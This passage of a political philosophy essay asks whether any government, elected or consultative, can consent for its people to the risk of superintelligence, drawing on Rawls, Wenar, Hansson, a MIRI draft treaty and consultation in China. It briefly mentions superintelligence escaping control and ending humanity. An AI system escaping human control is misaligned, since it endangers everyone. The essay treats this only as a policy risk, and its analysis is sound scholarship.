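Andrew Nathan made a related objection at the New York discussion, saying that Bell concentrates on choosing rulers and overlooks how a free society checks them afterwards. This is a serious problem for Bell's model, which has no elected chamber at the top, but less so for Bai's, which has an elected house, courts and a free press. Patten doubts that Bai's combination would last. He predicts that people with liberal freedoms would use them to demand democracy, and the government would then have to give way or take the freedoms back. An international agreement on superintelligence might have to last for decades, so other countries would have reason to worry about this instability.

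The case for meritocracy rests on results, so evidence could refute it. Ziliotti (2022), in *Questions for Hierarchical Confucianism*, cites research suggesting that social hierarchies damage the health and self-esteem of people at the bottom. She concludes that representative democracy would serve Confucian aims better. The research is a good reason for Confucians to be wary of ranking people. But Bai confines his hierarchy to politics, and we can learn little from the research about whether a selected chamber would judge a dangerous technology well.

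### Competence at something nobody has built

Some meritocrats think that able people are entitled to rule because their merits make it fitting. Steven Wall calls this view "natural aristocracy" and Bai's view "meritocratic instrumentalism". Bai rejects natural aristocracy because he does not see how anyone could tell that a person was fit to rule except by whether he had ruled well. He compares a ruler to a ship's pilot. One successful voyage may be luck, so selectors should examine many of a candidate's actions and look for qualities that reliably go with good results.

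Choosing officials by examination and past performance is sensible for a finance minister, but it doesn't help much with superintelligence. No government has yet permitted superintelligence, so no candidate has a record of dealing with it. An examination could test what is known about machine learning, but the examiners don't know whether anyone can control a system that outperforms all humans. If the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence are right about the danger, there might be no chance to recover from the first failure.

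Bai could reply that selectors should look at how officials handled similar decisions. An official who managed an epidemic or a nuclear plant well, listened to bad news and admitted what she did not know is probably a safer choice than one who hid an accident. I expect most democrats would agree, and voters could look for the same evidence. But such evidence is useful only if people can discuss it openly. Timothy Garton Ash, another speaker at the New York discussion, doubted that a genuine meritocracy could exist where nobody may publicly debate all the credible alternatives.

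Voters know no more than selectors about superintelligence, so this difficulty does not show that voters would decide better. But it weakens the meritocrat's case more than the democrat's, because the claim that everyone should have an equal say does not depend on expertise. The meritocrat has to show that some people are better at making the decision. Otherwise, those people have no special claim to make it. Bai himself says that no one can know for certain who is the most competent, which is one of his reasons for keeping competitive elections.

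### Obeying a good government without consenting

If selectors did find rulers with excellent judgement, people might have a duty to follow their directives, as fishermen should keep to a well-chosen quota. Raz did not think this kind of authority needed anyone's consent, which is part of the theory's appeal, since few people have ever consented to their governments. But it also means a government can meet his test perfectly without being able to claim that its people have agreed to anything.

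A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient to save her life. If the operation is in her interests, the doctor acts rightly, but the patient has not consented. A defender of meritocracy could argue that permitting superintelligence is similar, because most people do not understand the choice and future generations cannot make it. That may be a reason to think that rulers could permit it without consent, but it would not satisfy a condition of strong public buy-in, if buy-in means consent. Most adults are also more like a patient who is awake and can refuse, since they can understand a warning that something might kill them.

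Chan's theory gives the people's agreement a larger role, because he thinks that authority consists partly in their willing acceptance of those who rule them. Good service is therefore not enough by itself. Taisu Zhang, a third speaker in New York, gave a historical example. By the end of the Qing dynasty, the state's revenue had fallen from 8 or 9% of the economy to about 1% or less, so it could do little for anyone, yet the elite still regarded open examinations as the only just way to choose officials. If a whole population freely accepted such a system, its rulers would have a better claim to speak for it. But like the waiver of voting rights that Christiano allows, this acceptance would probably not cover a danger as great as extinction.

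### Where Rawls would put a meritocracy

If a meritocracy honoured human rights but did not consult its members, Rawls would class it as a benevolent absolutism, however able its rulers were. It would therefore lack the full standing of a decent people.

Bell's model is harder to classify. Village elections give people a part in village affairs, but top-level officials, who don't have to win elections, would decide on a treaty on superintelligence. The society might qualify as decent if the national government had to hear all the people's groups and answer their objections, but probably not if public hearings were optional.

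Bai's hybrid has a stronger claim, because the lower house gives everyone a vote and a voice in national politics. Bai's 2022 article reports that the philosopher Daniel Corrigan classed the hybrid as an "unspecified" kind of decent people, a category Rawls left open. Bai accepts the label with some irritation, because he thinks Rawls merely tolerated such societies while treating his own liberalism as morally superior.

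Even Bai's version has trouble with Rawls's rule that officials may not dismiss dissenters as incompetent, because Bai wants civic education to persuade citizens to stay out of decisions they cannot judge well. He can satisfy the rule if competence determines only who makes the final decision, and every group still gets a hearing and a proper answer. But he expects the lower house mainly to report whether people are satisfied and better off than before. Fishermen can report that a new port has ruined their catch, but they have no comparable experience of superintelligence, and by the time they do, it might be too late to change the decision.

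## What any government may agree to on its people's behalf

Defenders of consultation, elections and political meritocracy disagree about which governments can consent for their people, but they mostly base their answers on how a government is organized. Another view is that the answer depends first on what the government wants to do. Some decisions require much more authority than others, so a regime might have the right to sell a barrel of oil but not to accept a risk of extinction. On this view, neither winning an election nor consulting the public is enough to settle whether a government can consent.

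### Selling a people's oil

In *Property Rights and the Resource Curse* (2008), the philosopher Leif Wenar worked out a standard for when a government may sell its country's natural resources. He starts from Article 1 of the main human rights treaties, under which peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth. In practice, buyers treat whoever controls a territory by force as entitled to sell what lies under it. His main example is Equatorial Guinea, whose ruler, Teodoro Obiang, was selling oil to American companies while most citizens lived on less than a dollar a day. Wenar argues that, just as a thief cannot pass on ownership of a stolen watch, Obiang could not pass on ownership of the oil unless its owners, the citizens, had authorized him.

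Wenar leaves open whether a regime like Obiang's may issue currency or keep public order. He thinks "sovereignty no longer comes all in a piece", so a ruler has to justify each power separately.

Obiang could claim that his people had consented by raising no objection. Wenar replies that an owner's silence can authorize a sale only under three conditions. The owner must at least:

1. "be able to find out about the sales". Citizens need reliable general information about what the regime is selling, for how much, and who receives the money.
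2. "be able to stop the sales without incurring severe costs". The regime must provide some effective way to dissent, and citizens must be able to dissent peacefully without fearing exile, prison, torture or death.
3. "not be subject to extreme manipulation by the seller". Wenar thinks the North Korean government dominates its people so completely that they could not give even tacit assent.

These conditions make authorization possible. They do not show that anyone has given it.

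None of Wenar's conditions requires elections. He would accept an unelected legislature that advises the regime or, at a minimum, occasions when people can present petitions. Kazanistan would pass easily. But the second condition is about being able to stop a sale, and read literally, it rules out groups that can only advise. Wenar reads his conditions generously on purpose, so that oil companies could not defeat a legal case against the worst regimes by quarrelling over definitions. That reason makes sense in a lawsuit, but it does not apply to the question of whether a people has agreed to superintelligence.

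A court would need a threshold to apply the conditions. Wenar uses the ratings of Freedom House, an American organization that grades every country from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) on political rights and on civil liberties. He treats a 7 on either scale as conclusive proof that the people cannot have authorized a sale. The US government already used these ratings to decide which countries should receive aid, so American courts would find it hard to dismiss them as a campaigner's opinion. By his calculation, more than 600 million barrels of oil a year, about one in eight that the United States imported, came from sellers with no right to sell. A rating of 6 does not meet the threshold, and Freedom House's description of a 6 on political rights includes some monarchies that consult their subjects and accept petitions.

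Wenar argues in a footnote that acting in an owner's interests does not excuse selling her property without asking. A man who sells his neighbour's car this way has stolen it, even if he spends the money on her medical bills. A political meritocrat therefore could not defend selling the oil on the grounds that able rulers can do so in the people's interest. Wenar allows a possible exception for owners who are unable to decide for themselves, but a regime could not use it if it had caused the inability by keeping people uneducated, divided or poor. Similarly, a government that censors warnings about superintelligence could not then claim that its citizens know too little to be asked.

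Wenar later expanded the argument into a book, *Blood Oil* (2015), adding that citizens must be able to deliberate freely about how the state manages their resources. Gochberg (2017), reviewing *Blood Oil*, doubts that governments which endorse the people's ownership of resources agree on what it means. He also questions whether all democracies are equally good at combining their citizens' preferences. He worries that the poor in exporting countries would bear much of the cost if importers stopped buying. And if weak institutions cause both oil dependence and bad government, as some researchers argue, a boycott might not bring reform.

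The objections about the poor and about reform apply to Wenar's trade policy, not to his account of authorization. The doubt about meaning is more troublesome here. In *The oil curse* (2017), Wenar requires anyone who sells a country's oil to be accountable to its citizens, which sounds more demanding than having to receive their petitions. An official could accept the principle and still dispute whether an advisory assembly makes him accountable.

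Wenar compares citizens to shareholders, who may ignore how a company manages its assets but must be able to find out about it and influence it. Shareholders can outvote one of their number on whether to sell a warehouse, but not on whether to sell her kidney, because the kidney never belonged to the company. If people's lives are their own in this sense, a procedure good enough for selling oil may not be good enough for accepting a risk of death.

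### Debts that dictators leave behind

Lenders face a similar question when a dictator falls, because the new government normally inherits his debts. In 1927 the Russian jurist Alexander Sack argued that some of these debts are "odious" and do not bind the country. On the usual reading of his test, a debt is odious if the people did not consent to it, the money did not benefit them and the lender knew both facts.

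Courts have hardly ever applied this doctrine by name, but the Tinoco arbitration came close. The arbitrator, Taft, accepted that Tinoco could bind Costa Rica in its ordinary business. But he rejected the Royal Bank of Canada's claim for money it had paid out in the regime's last days, because the bank knew that Tinoco and his brother were about to go abroad and would use the money themselves.

Sack's test lets rulers bind their people in more cases than Wenar's does. Under Sack's test, a debt fails to bind the people only if they neither consented to it nor benefited from it, so a loan that paid for a useful port would bind them even if they had never agreed to it. A government that wanted to permit superintelligence for its people's good could appeal to this test. But a lender can find out whether a port is useful before paying for it, while nobody yet knows whether superintelligence would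 benefit anyone.

A new government that inherits an odious debt can refuse to pay it. In *Odious Debt* (2006), the economists Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer suggested that an international body could declare a regime odious in advance, so that lenders would know later governments need not repay them. Advance warning would be useful for loans but essential for superintelligence, because a new government that repudiated its predecessor's permission would achieve nothing if the system were already out of control.

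### Risking other people's lives

In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that the informed consent doctors need before putting a patient at risk is not a suitable model for technologies that put a population at risk. A surgeon knows who the patient is, whereas nobody can list everyone a factory or a dam will affect. Hansson also shares van de Poel's worry about giving everyone a veto. If 10,000 people live near a proposed plant and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 22,000.

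Hansson considers another difference more important. Informed consent lets people accept or reject an option that experts have prepared, while citizens often want to help decide what the options are. A referendum on one company's plan for superintelligence would give no suitable option to voters who wanted AI for medical research and nothing more general.

In an earlier paper, *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposed a different test. A person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but they may override that right if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic is an example. Drivers endanger a cyclist, but she also eats food that lorries deliver and may need an ambulance. A risk that passes the test is justified whether or not she has consented to it.

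Rawls puts the right to life among the human rights that limit every regime, including elected ones. The right cannot forbid every risk of death, because then governments could not build roads. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) gives some idea of which risks it does forbid. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the houses below, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life, because officials knew of the danger, did too little about it and did not tell the residents. It made no difference that Turkey held elections. A government that permitted superintelligence despite serious warnings would face much the same complaint, though the size of the risk is far more disputed than it was at the tip.

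People who lived beside the tip could in principle have moved away, but no one can escape a danger to the whole world by emigrating. Someone who leaves in protest still faces the risk and loses whatever say she had.

Nor can a government consent for foreigners, who have given it no authority. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll showered fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and the radio operator died six months later. An elected government had ordered the test, but the fishermen had no vote in its election. Even if everyone in the United States and China, about 1.7 billion people, agreed to superintelligence, nearly four-fifths of the more than 8 billion people at risk would have had no say.

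Children are a harder case, because someone has to decide for them. Parents may agree to a dangerous operation on a sick child if she needs it, but they may not risk her life for somebody else's benefit. A government that accepted the danger of superintelligence for its children would need to show that the children themselves stood to gain enough to justify it.

The case of future generations is less clear. If superintelligence killed everyone, those generations would never exist, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can wrong a person who never exists. Humanity's end may still be terrible, but that objection is not about consent. People born into a world that superintelligence had damaged but not destroyed would have a more ordinary complaint, because they would exist.

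### Whether any government could consent

These difficulties support the strong conclusion that no government of any kind may consent to superintelligence for its people. Their lives are not common property for a government to dispose of. They cannot all have a veto, so some of them will face the danger against their will. They cannot escape it by leaving, and most of the people at risk are not the government's own.

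One reply to the strong conclusion is that governments impose lethal risks all the time. They set speed limits that they know will lead to some deaths, license chemical plants and keep nuclear weapons. In July 1945 the American government tested the first atomic bomb after its physicists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but it did not consult the public, which knew nothing of the project. If the strong conclusion applies to all these risks, hardly any government has ever behaved acceptably.

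The reply works well against the claim that a government may never expose people to a risk of death without their individual agreement. But people tolerate the familiar risks for reasons that may not apply to superintelligence. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, out of a population of about 340 million, so the average person's annual risk is roughly 1 in 8,500. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, which is about 850 times that annual risk. The 10% is a guess and could be far too high, but even a thousandth of it would expose every person alive to about the same risk as a year on American roads, and the deaths would all come at once.

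After people die on the roads, the survivors can also lower the speed limit. Hansson's test depends on a system like this, in which people share the risks and benefits and can correct an unfair arrangement. Superintelligence might pass the test if the danger were small, the gains were large and everyone shared in them. Nobody has shown that any of these conditions holds, and a developer's promise to share the gains would not be enough.

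The 1945 test also shows that a democracy can fail Wenar's first condition. If an elected government approved superintelligence as a military secret, its citizens could not find out about the decision, let alone stop it.

The strong conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form. Governments may sometimes have good enough reasons to impose a risk of death, but those reasons do not show that people have agreed to it. A health ministry can defend a compulsory vaccine by pointing to the lives it saves, without claiming that the people who refused it consented. A government could defend permission for superintelligence in the same way. But it would then be claiming only to be right about the risk, and the Statement on Superintelligence calls for public buy-in as well as a scientific consensus on safety.

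### Agreeing to a ban and agreeing to lift it

Even if no government can consent to the danger of superintelligence, a government can still sign a treaty that bans it, because such a treaty does not accept the danger. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Soviet citizens had never had a free vote on the matter, but it would have been odd to object that their government needed their consent before it stopped contaminating their milk with fallout.

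If a government bans superintelligence without its people's consent, they can still change their minds later, but they might not be able to if it permits superintelligence. Similarly, a neighbour who keeps someone's spare key may lock a door he finds open, because the owner can unlock it, but he may not let a stranger move in. A ban therefore seems to need only standing and enough political authority to make engineers obey it. The Chinese government could sign a ban even if it had no authority to accept the danger of superintelligence for its people.

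The asymmetry is not perfect. If superintelligence would cure cancer, some patients would die because of a ban, and lifting it later would not help them. They have a serious complaint, but governments generally have a stronger duty not to endanger people than to rescue them by every possible means. A ban could also still allow much of the medical benefit.

A draft treaty published in November 2025 shows how much the details of a ban matter. Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with methods like today's would probably kill everyone. They present the draft as one form that the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could take. It would ban anyone from training an AI system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Training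 runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor all large groups of AI chips. The draft would make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The draft treaty would also let members enforce the ban against countries that never joined. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb equipment if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues limit such attacks to what is necessary and proportionate, and require the attacker to explain its actions publicly. Even so, an attack might kill a night watchman at a data centre in a country that had not signed. A treaty of this kind restrains its members' AI companies but also endangers some foreigners, and that danger needs its own justification. Scher and colleagues base theirs on self-defence.

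The ban would have unlimited duration, and no article specifies when it should end, so lifting it would require amending the treaty. An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, has the power to do this, and an amendment takes effect once all members of the council agree. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that revisions require "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the council's agreement. Unless the council had admitted other members by then, two governments could end the ban for the whole world.

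The other countries' position would be rather like that of the groups in Kazanistan. They could recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join the council's debates if invited. The council would have to explain its own proposed amendments to them but not answer their objections, so they would be owed less than Rawls says a decent government owes a group such as fishermen. A country that disagreed could withdraw with a year's notice, but only after giving up its large groups of chips, and it would still face whatever the council had permitted.

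Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers should have been solving AI control problems for years and agree on which methods work. There should be strong protection against misuse, and any project to build superintelligence should be cautious and globally monitored. World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Public buy-in is not on the list, although Scher and colleagues quote that condition at the start of their paper. They offer the draft as an illustration for governments to negotiate over, so the omission may not be deliberate. Even so, the treaty would leave out the second half of the Statement on Superintelligence.

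Because the council acts only by consensus, either Washington or Beijing could protect the ban by blocking an amendment to lift it, but either could also block an amendment to make it stricter. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would take 81 times as much computation today. The draft restricts research to slow this trend, but if some of that research continued anyway, one government could let the ban weaken by refusing to lower the limit. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower it in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval.

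A treaty that reflected this asymmetry would make its limit easier to lower than to raise. For example, either government might be able to lower the limit alone, while raising it would require approval from both governments and most of the other members, along with some evidence that their publics agreed.

### The parallel with solar geoengineering

Philosophers and social scientists have argued at length about solar geoengineering, another technology that one country could impose on everyone. It would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. A rich state could probably afford to do it alone. The effects would reach every country, and some might get less rain.

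In 2009, a group of British academics proposed the Oxford Principles, under which geoengineering researchers should consult the people their work affects and, ideally, obtain their prior informed consent. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong complains that writers on the subject seldom explain what they mean by consent. He distinguishes explicit consent, which people state, from implied consent, which others infer from their conduct, and hypothetical consent, which people would give under suitable conditions. He observes that writers have mostly assumed the explicit kind.

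None of these three kinds of consent works well for superintelligence, which Wong was not discussing. Requiring everyone's explicit consent would give each person a veto, which is the problem Hansson raised. Implied consent requires conduct that expresses agreement, and a student who uses a chatbot for her homework has not accepted a risk of extinction. Hypothetical consent is more promising as a way to test whether a policy is fair. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is not an agreement people have actually made.

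In *Why Solar Radiation Management Geoengineering and Democracy Won't Mix* (2013), the sociologist Bronislaw Szerszynski and colleagues doubt that democracy could handle the technology. They argue that nobody could learn its full effects without deploying it on the whole planet, and that people could not opt out. Countries would quarrel over whether it had caused a particular drought. A small body of experts would have to run it centrally for a long time, which would leave little room for dissent.

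Joshua Horton and colleagues reject this argument in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (2018). They deny that a technology has a fixed political character, and they think democratic institutions are resilient enough to manage solar geoengineering, which in their view might not require excessive rule by experts or concentrate power. They also say that democracy has never included a right to opt out of collective decisions. They do not claim that governments are even likely to run geoengineering democratically.

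Horton and colleagues are right that a country can be democratic without letting people opt out of its decisions. A pacifist, for example, has to pay taxes that fund the army. But this shows only that a democratic decision can bind her, so their argument supports a government's authority to govern more than its authority to consent on its people's behalf.

Szerszynski and colleagues' worry about central control seems more serious for superintelligence than for geoengineering. Scher and colleagues think that if someone did manage to build a controllable superintelligence on the present path, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They admit that the ban they propose could also help authoritarian governments, since officials would monitor chips and track researchers, but they consider this the smaller danger.

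A government could also claim its people's consent to geoengineering more easily because they could later withdraw it, which may not be possible with superintelligence. The government could start with a small amount, watch the results and ask its people again each year. Stopping suddenly after decades would cause rapid warming, but the government could phase it out gradually.

In 2021, researchers at Harvard planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for a later geoengineering experiment. The flight would have released no particles. The Saami Council, which represents organizations of the indigenous Saami people in four countries, objected along with Swedish environmental groups. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight the following month, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. The objectors' joint protest stopped the test, though none of them had a legal veto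 and nobody held a vote. Their approval would have counted for much less, because they could not have agreed to geoengineering on behalf of anyone else.

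## Whether any state without elections consults as Rawls requires

A government without elections could use Rawls's account to claim its people's consent only if it consulted them as he describes. Rawls never said that any government does. But most of his guidelines for Kazanistan are about what officials do, so a researcher can check a real state against them by asking four questions:

1. Does the government consult every group, through bodies that include some of the group's own members?
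2. Can people object without fear of punishment?
3. Do officials owe objectors a reasoned reply, and do they give one?
4. Can objections change the outcome?

Rawls does not ask the fourth question himself, but he requires rulers to weigh objections, and it would be hard to believe they were doing so if decades of objections never changed anything. The answers may also vary by subject, since a government may listen to complaints about drains but not about missiles.

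### Qatar, Oman and Singapore

Förster accepts that no existing regime meets Rawls's full standard for a decent society, so she looked for "aspiring" decent societies, which promote his criteria but sometimes fall short of them. She excluded, in order, states that were not autonomous, democracies, states that denied any of the four human rights on Rawls's list, and unstable regimes. She compared the remaining nine using reports on 2000 to 2009, mainly from the US State Department, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Qatar and Singapore passed, as did Oman with some deficits, but only if formal equality is read weakly. In Qatar, for example, a sister inherited half as much as her brother.

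The political scientist Michael Doyle had already suggested several Gulf monarchies as candidates in 2006, and thought Oman fit best. Förster rejected two of Doyle's candidates, Bahrain and Kuwait, because of repeated reports that police abused detainees, for which the authorities seldom punished anyone. Brunei's institutions came close to Rawls's model. Villagers there elect councils by secret vote, and the councils can take local complaints to a minister. But Brunei failed on human rights, partly because women could not own property.

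Of real states, Oman looks most like Kazanistan. In the years Förster studied, all adult citizens could elect a Consultative Council, which questioned some ministers and reviewed economic and social laws. The sultan toured the country every year to hear complaints, and he alone made the final decisions. But the council had no authority over foreign affairs, defence or security. A treaty on superintelligence would involve all three, so the council would have had no role in approving it.

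Qatar raises a problem about who belongs to the people. By Förster's figures, only 225,000 of its 1.8 million residents were citizens, and 50,000 people could vote for its municipal council in 2007. Qatar's government could reply that Rawls requires it to consult its members, and that foreign workers are not members. But foreign workers would face the dangers of superintelligence too, and for many of them, no other government would do any better at consulting them.

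Förster expected Qatar to become more democratic. In 2021 it held its first election for two-thirds of a national advisory council, but in 2024 voters approved constitutional changes that let the emir appoint the whole council again. Singapore holds regular national elections, though one party has always won them, so even if it is decent, it does not show that a state can consult well without elections.

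Förster's method also leaves out the part of Rawls's account that matters most for consent, which is whether rulers answer objections. She asked whether a country had elections, parties, consultative institutions or access to the ruler, and in principle one of these could be enough. She also dropped the requirement that officials sincerely believe the law serves the common good, because she found no satisfactory way to measure it. These choices are reasonable in a study of which regimes might keep the peace, but they mean that none of her three countries has been shown to give people who object a proper reply.

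El Amine (2021), in *Political Liberalism, Western History, and the Conjectural Non-West*, argues that decent societies are impossible on Rawls's own account of how institutions develop. Rawls assumes that these societies have religious diversity and a modern state that takes part in the international system. He uses the same features to explain why Western societies became liberal, so a decent society should become liberal too. Her argument is a good criticism of Rawls's consistency, but it is weaker as a prediction, because China has long had a modern state and many religions without becoming liberal.

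### China's claim to consult everyone

The official principle of Chinese government is democratic centralism. In Lenin's version, party members discuss a question openly until they vote, and then they all carry out the majority's decision. Chinese Communists added the "mass line", in which officials repeatedly gather ordinary people's views, turn them into policy and take the policy back to the people.

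In *Decent Democratic Centralism*, the American philosopher Stephen Angle (2005) thinks a reformed version of this system might be legitimate, both by the standards of Chinese political theory and by Rawls's standard of decency. In another article from the same year, he concluded that democratic centralism did not yet adequately support people's right to take part in politics. The reform he stressed was a larger role for consultative institutions, drawing on Chinese proposals and similar institutions in Japan. Chinese journals printed translations of *Decent Democratic Centralism* in 2006 and 2007, according to Angle's CV (2026), so Chinese readers could at that time openly consider the idea that their system needed reform to be decent.

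In 2003 the political scientist Pan Wei proposed that China adopt a "consultative rule of law", without competitive national elections. He wanted a neutral civil service, autonomous courts, independent bodies to fight corruption and audit the government, and extensive consultation. He also wanted freedom of speech, the press, assembly and association, which goes further than Rawls's list of human rights. If China had made these changes, it would have had a serious claim to be decent, but it has since moved away from most of them.

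The history of the mass line gives some reason to doubt that better consultative bodies would be enough. In *Theoretical Implications of Democratic Centralism*, Taru Salmenkari reviews research suggesting that the mass line worked best while the Communists were guerrillas who depended on peasants for their survival. Popular influence faded once the Party had a monopoly of power. New media made it easier for leaders to address the people, but not correspondingly easier for the people to answer. This is consistent with Pettit's view, since the guerrillas listened because the peasants could refuse to help them, and refusing became much more dangerous after 1949.

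China's government says the country is already a democracy. In December 2021, a few days before President Biden's Summit for Democracy, the State Council published a white paper on the subject. *China: Democracy That Works* describes a "whole-process people's democracy", in which people elect deputies to local congresses and take part in consultation, decision-making, management and oversight between elections. It criticizes countries where people have a voice only on polling day. Its tests for judging a political system include whether the public can express its demands without hindrance and whether there are effective restraints on power. Rawls could have accepted both tests. But the white paper treats Communist Party leadership as the guarantee of the whole process and does not explain how anyone could use the process to object to that leadership.

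The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is the body most like a decent consultation hierarchy. Its national committee has more than 2,000 members from 34 sectors, including trade unions, women's organizations, scientists, farming, religions, ethnic minorities and eight small parties. On paper, this closely resembles the estates and associations Rawls took from Hegel. However, the sectors do not elect their members, and the conference can only advise.

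*A State of Moral Confucian*, a hostile account on the website of the New Paradigms Forum, points out that the Communist Party decides whether the eight parties may exist and what they may say, and does not feel obliged to follow their advice. When some citizens tried to register a China Democracy Party in 1998, officials refused, and courts later sentenced three of the new party's leaders to between 11 and 13 years in prison. So the government consults representatives of many groups, but a group cannot gain representation by organizing.

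Some of Beijing's defenders would deny that this is a fault. Sinification's *Why Chinese Democracy is Better than Western Democracy* summarizes Tsinghua University professor Yan Yilong's argument that Chinese democracy recognizes "the people" as a whole and so can protect their overall and long-term interests. This resembles the case for political meritocracy, but it fits badly with Rawls, whose decent society consults separate groups because their interests differ and has to answer each of them. If officials already know what is good for the people as a whole, they can take a group's dissent only as a sign that the group has misunderstood its own interests.

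### Sewage plants and land disputes

Local consultation in China is more impressive. In 2005 the leaders of Zeguo, a township in Zhejiang province, had a list of 30 construction projects but could afford only about a third of them. James Fishkin, Baogang He and colleagues helped the leaders hold a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people complete a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then complete the same questionnaire again. The organizers selected 275 residents, and 235 took part.

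After a day of discussion, the participants gave higher priority to sewage treatment and lower priority to some roads. The local congress then adopted the 12 projects they had ranked highest. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place*, which Fishkin and colleagues published in 2010, reports that participants also learned a good deal about the projects.

Zeguo's leaders did more than Rawls asks in one respect, because they let the residents' ranking settle the matter instead of merely replying to it. But the poll had no groups with their own representatives, and men were overrepresented. The leaders also wrote the list of projects, so the residents could choose a sewage plant over a road but could not propose an audit of the leaders' spending. Fishkin and colleagues had also helped design the event they were evaluating.

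*Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017) describes many other experiments. He and Warren define deliberation as influence through reasons, without threats or rewards, and argue that rulers can allow it while keeping the power to decide. Their evidence comes partly from He's visits to eight provinces and cities between 2014 and 2016. Haining, for example, set up a pool of 100 jurors, 40 of them ordinary citizens. A person with a grievance against officials could choose jurors from the pool to vote on whether the complaint was justified, and the city had to announce the result at once.

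The subjects of these discussions had also become more serious. When He suggested in 2005 that citizens' juries should consider petitions against officials, people at a Beijing workshop dismissed the idea as too idealistic. A decade later, several cities were using juries this way, and residents were debating land seizures and compensation in public. In Huizhou, officials used a modified deliberative poll to settle claims by women who had married outside their villages and wanted an equal share of village wealth. The Huizhou case is a real counterpart to Rawls's story about the reform of women's rights in Kazanistan.

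He and Warren also searched a legal database for official documents about public hearings. The number rose from 193 in 2001 to 1,833 in 2010, then fell to 1,476 in 2016. These documents include procedural rules and announcements as well as reports of results, and the count doesn't measure how many hearings changed a decision.

Baogang He and Mark Warren acknowledge that most deliberation in China is local, that it tends to concern municipal and economic subjects, and that leaders choose what people may discuss. The Party issued directives encouraging "consultative democracy" in 2013 and 2015, while also increasing pressure on dissidents and universities and forbidding discussion of constitutional democracy. They think deliberation could eventually push China towards democracy, because people come to expect a hearing and officials may turn to votes when discussion fails to produce agreement.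 But they think it is more likely to help the Party stay in power, at least in the short term.

One motive they attribute to officials is especially relevant to consent. An official who says "I decide" takes the blame if things go wrong, so officials have a reason to say "we decide" and share the responsibility with citizens. In Zeguo this was fair, since the residents did decide. But if a government asked for comments on superintelligence and then did what it had already planned, it could use the consultation to make citizens share the blame for a decision they had no part in making.

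### Vietnamese firms and Chinese deputies

Because local leaders choose when to consult, it is hard to know whether consultation changes people's attitudes or popular leaders simply consult more. Edmund Malesky and Markus Taussig addressed this problem with a field experiment in Vietnam, reported in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* (2019). They let randomly selected firms comment on a draft regulation about hazardous chemicals and compared them with firms that could not. The firms that could comment came to think better of the government's authority to regulate. They were also more willing to let inspectors into their factories and more likely to follow the rules there.

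Because the experiment was randomized, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the Chinese case studies. It shows that people may accept a rule more readily after a hearing, even in a state without competitive elections. But a factory owner who obeys a chemical safety rule has not consented on behalf of her workers, who breathe the fumes and were not invited to comment. In an earlier article, *The Danger of Not Listening to Firms* (2017), Malesky and Taussig argued that the benefits of participation depend on whether the government responds.

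In *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), Rory Truex studied how simply knowing that consultation exists affects people's opinions of the government. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, had opened online pages where people could comment on draft laws. In a survey of Chinese internet users, Truex showed these pages to a randomly chosen group. Those who saw them were more satisfied with the regime and thought it more responsive, but only among less educated people with few political connections. The experiment didn't measure whether the government took comments into account, so it also shows how a government could gain some of the benefits of consultation without changing any laws in response to comments.

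In *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), Truex found that deputies to the congress do convey their constituents' concerns, but mainly on subjects that do not threaten the regime. He calls this "representation within bounds". A deputy can raise the problem of poor rural schools, for example, but will not propose competitive elections. It is not obvious whether the dangers of superintelligence would fall within these bounds. Leaders might welcome a warning about a technology that could escape their control, but be less receptive to advice that the country's main AI programme should stop.

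### Two rules for AI companies

China's regulation of AI gives some idea of how its government consults about the technology itself. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI services such as chatbots and invited comments for 30 days. The final measures appeared in July, and they were considerably milder:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
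|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public | The same, but exempts developers who offer no service to the public in mainland China |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
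| Banned output | Providers must retrain the model within three months | Providers must act promptly, with no fixed deadline |
| Identity | Users must give their real identity | No separate requirement |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if no other law applies | No specific amounts |

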